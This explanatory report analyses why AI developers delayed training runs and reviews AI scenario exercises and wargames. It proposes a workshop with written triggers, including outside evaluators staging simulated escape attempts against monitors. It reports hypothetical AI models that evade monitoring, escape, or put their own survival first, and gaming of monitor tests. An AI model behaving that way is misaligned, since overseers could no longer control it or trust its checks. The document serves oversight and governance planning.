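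The fourth question, about time, applies differently to AI developers because they create most of their own time pressure, whereas usually somebody else sets the deadline. Slowing down together would therefore also give them longer to think. Leaders who believe they have very little time may become hypervigilant. OpenAI's proposal showed some signs of haste, such as the missing details about enforcement, but it built on an essay Pachocki had published eight days earlier and invited others to improve the idea.

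### Other explanations

The behavioural theory of the firm may also explain these events, as an alternative to conflict theory. It predicts that organisations search for solutions after something goes wrong, and pay less attention to forecasts. OpenAI's two pauses fit this theory because both followed incidents, even though Altman had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". Anthropic's November delay fits less well if, as Amodei said, no incident prompted it. But it came after four months of incidents across the industry, which may still have influenced it.

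Investors may also have influenced the companies' decisions. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026. A reputation for safety could attract buyers, while a long delay could put them off, and a few short pauses might satisfy both concerns. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in a listing that raised a record $81 billion, and it announced the training delay 11 days later. These dates don't settle whether investors influenced the delay. A delay meant to impress buyers would have done more good before the listing, but a company that wanted to protect its share price had more reason to keep bad news until afterwards.

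The companies also faced possible regulation. Senators from both parties called for investigations, and firms sometimes act voluntarily to avoid stricter laws. Amodei's second essay doesn't look like an attempt to avoid them, because he asked for binding rules, wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. But a leading company can benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. Supporting a rule is also easier than obeying it, and no such law existed yet.

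Some of the clearest evidence is for staff pressure. AI researchers are hard to replace, many of them publicly asked for more caution, and Amodei's first essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and he may have started the 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Staff pressure is also compatible with careful thought. At Alpha-a, the directors who doubted the strategy could not get the company to reconsider it. If employees at AI companies made their leaders consider a danger the leaders would rather have ignored, the pressure helped the warning reach them.

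These pressures all grew at about the same time, so the order of events can't show which of them had an effect. Amodei and Altman were also writing for investors, regulators, employees and competitors, and each group gave them a reason to sound careful. A few months of such statements are not enough to show whether leaders changed course because they had weighed the danger, because they had to, or because it suited them.

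## Scenario exercises about AI and how a developer could use them

Several research groups run exercises in which people act out decisions about advanced AI. In an afternoon, players can postpone a dangerous system, sign a treaty and discover that a competitor has cheated. Some players have been government officials or AI company employees, who may face such decisions at work.

### Intelligence Rising

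Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI. Its designers, from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, wanted to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Two of the four teams play as governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play as technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team can take two actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a competitor. It also divides its research between making AI more capable and making it safer. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most powerful kind of AI in the game, a final roll helps determine whether it is safe. A full game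 takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of the designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four were for AI companies. Some patterns recurred:

- Companies racing for the most powerful AI either neglected safety until near the end or tried to get governments to share the cost of it.
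- Governments that negotiated in the last turns usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one cheated.
- No team put off deploying its finished AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.
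- Pausing earlier, before anyone had reached that level, often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic.

If real companies behave like these teams, a developer should decide whether to delay a new model long before it is ready. By the last turn, a team has spent hours building its AI and often believes that a competitor is close behind.

The evidence for these patterns is thin. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of it comes from their memories.

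### The AI Futures Project's exercise and scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Eli Lifland belongs, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe it as their best guess about the effects of superhuman AI. The story has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, and the choices of the American and Chinese governments help determine which one happens.

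The group also runs an exercise based on the story. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff, and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of the original forecast. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

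A later version starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from a Montréal AI safety group, lists separate roles for the company's leaders and its safety team. This helps in studying how a company responds to warnings, because the leaders and the safety team can disagree in front of everyone.

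More than 200 people have taken part in the *AI 2027* exercise, according to SHRM, a human resources association. Much less is public about its rules and results than about those of Intelligence Rising. A commenter on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* complained that the summary of *AI 2027* contained "precious little mechanical information" about the exercise.

The outcome seems to depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In one session, a cautious and competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious government, but it had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and the AIs won easily.

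The AI Futures Project has since published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*. In a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses it as an example of "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. In the scenario, the United States and China become very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. Lifland also describes a fallback in case China refuses a deal. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

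### Exercises for officials and AI companies

The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a crisis.

Another report in the same series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* on economic and social disruption, covers 26 two-hour games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. They thought that adopting AI faster could make the United States less stable, but that slowing down could mean losing ground to China. They found no easy answer to this dilemma.

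*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with serving officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior policymakers played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards.

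The officials had not agreed beforehand when an AI incident would become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was.

AI companies hold exercises too, but they say little about them. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, describes executives at several companies planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

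According to Ya Libnan, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that companies can shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Preparing for a disaster that might happen anyway is sensible, but executives could do all of this without asking whether their own plans make the disaster more likely. Rehearsing only the aftermath therefore doesn't test a company's strategy.

### Whether an exercise has changed a decision

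The published accounts of these exercises do not identify any company or government that changed a decision because of one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that playing can greatly change people's beliefs, but they base this on their impressions during and just after games. Adler's title suggests that his session changed his thinking, but he had already left OpenAI and was no longer in a position to delay a training run there.

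*ParEvo* (Davies, Hobson and colleagues, 2023) tried to evaluate exercises more systematically. It examined two that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held in 2021 and 2022. In the first, 11 experts imagined how the world might govern risky biological research. In the second, 10 researchers, most of them early in their careers, imagined how the study of global risk might develop.

Both groups used a website called ParEvo. Everyone read the same opening paragraph and anonymously wrote what happened next. They then read one another's paragraphs and each chose one to continue. After eight rounds, the first group had 11 complete stories and the second had 9, along with many abandoned ones.

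Davies and colleagues tried several ways of assessing the results:

- They measured how much the stories differed by counting the links between them on a branching diagram. The first group's stories had less in common.
- They asked participants which stories were most and least likely, and most and least desirable. Some participants judged a story the most likely of all while others judged it the least likely.
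- They asked participants to sort the stories into two piles and explain the most important difference between them.
- They asked what was surprising. In the second exercise, six people were surprised that the stories did not include a major catastrophe.

The last result matters for a developer because even researchers who study catastrophes may leave them out of their stories. A facilitator should ask directly for a story that includes one.

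These methods describe what happened in an exercise, but it was much harder to find out what happened afterwards. Some organisers hoped to influence a strategic plan or revise a procedure for managing risk, but each exercise had different aims, so no single measure of success would suit them all. Organisers also had no duty to tell the website's administrator about later effects, and privacy rules limited what he could publish. Davies and colleagues suggest interviewing participants again later, using the participants' own predictions of how the exercise would influence them to decide what to look for.

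Even with good follow-up, it would be hard to tell whether an exercise caused a later decision. Suppose a developer holds an exercise in January and delays a training run in March. The delay could be a response to something that happened in February, such as a competitor's model escaping or an important customer complaining. Minutes might show whether anyone mentioned the exercise when the company made its decision. It would be better still if the leaders wrote down their preferred decision just before the exercise and again just after it.

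### Why the results could mislead

Exercises can produce results that their designers built in. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They found that companies outpaced governments in most games. The game is therefore poor evidence that this would happen in the real world, though it may well. The three facilitators also helped to design the game and write the paper, which the paper acknowledges as a source of bias.

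The AI Futures Project's exercise has a similar problem. Earlier wargames helped inform *AI 2027*, and that scenario then set the pace of the exercise. If a session unfolds much as the scenario predicted, the match adds little evidence for the prediction.

An exercise can be useful without predicting anything. A fire drill may reveal that someone has locked the emergency exit, even though it doesn't show how likely a fire is. Similarly, an AI exercise can reveal that nobody in a company knows who has the authority to stop a training run.

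Players may also behave differently because nothing is at stake. They could be more reckless because nobody dies if they deploy a dangerous AI, or more cautious because they lose no bonus by pausing, and it is hard to tell which. Intelligence Rising also gives each team its own conditions for winning, and people who have played for four hours may want to see how the story ends. This could partly explain why no team delayed deployment. On the other hand, at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, and one might have expected them to be unusually careful.

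Another objection is that vivid stories about a race may make racing seem inevitable. In Phadnis and colleagues' workshops, experts who considered a single scenario tended to move towards investments that suited it. Leaders who play through one AI race after another might likewise come to see speed as the only safe strategy. The worry is reasonable, but none of these accounts includes a test of it.

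After years of watching games of Intelligence Rising, its facilitators were more worried about where an AI race could lead. They were also more willing to accept China winning one, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. However, they are only three people, and they already studied AI risk.

### A design for deciding whether to delay a training run

Suppose an AI developer plans to start its largest training run on 1 March. In early January its safety staff report that the current model sometimes evades monitoring in tests, and that the next one will probably be better at it. The leaders have to decide whether to delay the run.

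The design below adapts scenario workshops companies have used. Support for each feature is *experimental* if it comes from an experiment on that feature, *case-based* if it comes from what happened in particular organisations, and *inferred* if it is only a reasonable conclusion from other findings.

#### Private interviews

An outsider first interviews each leader alone, using conflict theory's four questions: how risky it would be to start on time, how risky it would be to delay, whether a better option probably exists, and whether there is time to find it. Each leader also writes down the decision they would make that day and seals it in an envelope.

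The evidence for the interviews comes from case studies. At Beta Co, ABC Co and Alpha-a, the interviews brought out hopes and doubts that a formal meeting might have missed. But three of Alpha-a's critics withdrew after the facilitators circulated everyone's anonymous remarks. The interviewer should therefore tell the group only how far opinions differ, without quoting anyone. This precaution is based on one failure and may not be enough in a small team.

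#### A workable alternative

Before the workshop, a few employees prepare at least one alternative that the company could really choose. One might be to delay the run by eight weeks to improve the monitoring. Another might be to start on time but wait 60 days before using the new model for AI research.

The employees should estimate what each option would cost and how much safer it would make the company. Suppose an eight-week delay would cost $400 million and a serious escape would cost the company $10 billion. The delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an escape by more than four percentage points. Counting the harm to everyone else would lower that threshold. The employees also need to say what work they would finish during the delay, since Lifland's estimates suggest that merely starting a run later does little to slow dangerous capabilities.

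The evidence for preparing an alternative comes partly from experiments, in which frightening health messages worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective. It also comes from the case of Beta Co, whose managers found no workable option and kept their old strategy. It is an inference that AI executives would respond in the same way.

#### People with authority

The chief executive, the finance director, the heads of research and safety, and a board member who can approve a delay should attend the exercise. The support for this comes from case evidence. Alpha-a's scenarios supported other options, but the people who could have chosen them had already left the exercise.

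If the chief executive says beforehand that no evidence would justify a delay, it would be better to take the warning straight to the board. The group should also include somebody who really disagrees with the current plan, because in experiments real dissenters prompted better solutions than people playing devil's advocate.

#### Several futures

The group then considers how each option would turn out in four futures:

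1. Competitors keep racing, and the monitoring problem proves minor.
2. Competitors keep racing, and the new model escapes.
3. The two nearest competitors also slow down.
4. A competitor's model causes a disaster, and governments stop all large training runs.

Experiments with the business game and the simulated fishery support using several futures. But no experiment has tested the third future, in which competitors slow down. The case for including it is inferred from the danger of showing people only one kind of future.

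The leaders may consider the third future desirable but unlikely. For such cases, Davies and colleagues recommend asking what would help bring it about and how to take advantage of it if it happens. For instance, the company could publicly announce its delay and publish evidence that competitors could check. Some of the group could spend half an hour playing a competitor that has just heard the announcement. This might expose careless assumptions about how competitors would react, but it would not be a forecast. Even the players of Intelligence Rising found some roles hard to portray.

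#### Written triggers

Finally, the group agrees on what would make it change the date, who must act and when. The table gives an example.

| Date | What the company checks | What happens | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Outside evaluators stage 100 simulated escape attempts | If the monitors catch fewer than 95, the run moves to 26 April | Head of research |
| 10 April | Whether both of the nearest competitors have publicly postponed similar runs | If they have and this run has not started, it moves to 7 June | Chief executive |
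| One week before any new start date | The evaluators repeat the test | If the monitors still catch fewer than 95, the run cannot start until the board approves a new plan | Chair of the board's safety committee |

Under these rules, the run can still start on 1 March if the monitors pass the first test. An exercise that could only end in a delay would not test the company's plan fairly.

The evidence for written triggers comes from individual cases. The European officials lost time because they had none, but nobody ran the same exercise with triggers for comparison. In this example, the run stays stopped if the board fails to meet, because nothing happened when British officials missed their deadlines after Exercise Cygnus. The example uses outside evaluators because a research team might be reluctant to record a failed test that would stop its own work, just as the bank's lending officers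 were reluctant to downgrade borrowers. Both of these design choices are inferences from the cases.

After the workshop, the leaders write down their preferred decision again and compare it with the one in the envelope. Six months later, someone outside the project checks whether the company acted on its triggers.

### What nobody has tested at an AI developer

No published study has tested any part of this design at an AI developer. That includes the private interviews, the prepared alternative, the presence of people with authority, the future in which competitors slow down, and the triggers with owners and dates. Nobody has tested the combination either. Developers have written triggers into their safety policies and delayed training runs in 2026, but this does not show that an exercise would have improved their decisions.

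Some features could backfire. Employees who know that a test can stop a run might train the monitors to pass that particular test. A chief executive could use a prepared alternative to make a small delay look like a full response. The evaluators should therefore keep the details of their escape attempts secret, and the safety staff should be free to propose a longer delay.

The company should set a decision date before the first interview and keep to it even if the scenarios are unfinished, so that the exercise doesn't become a way to procrastinate.
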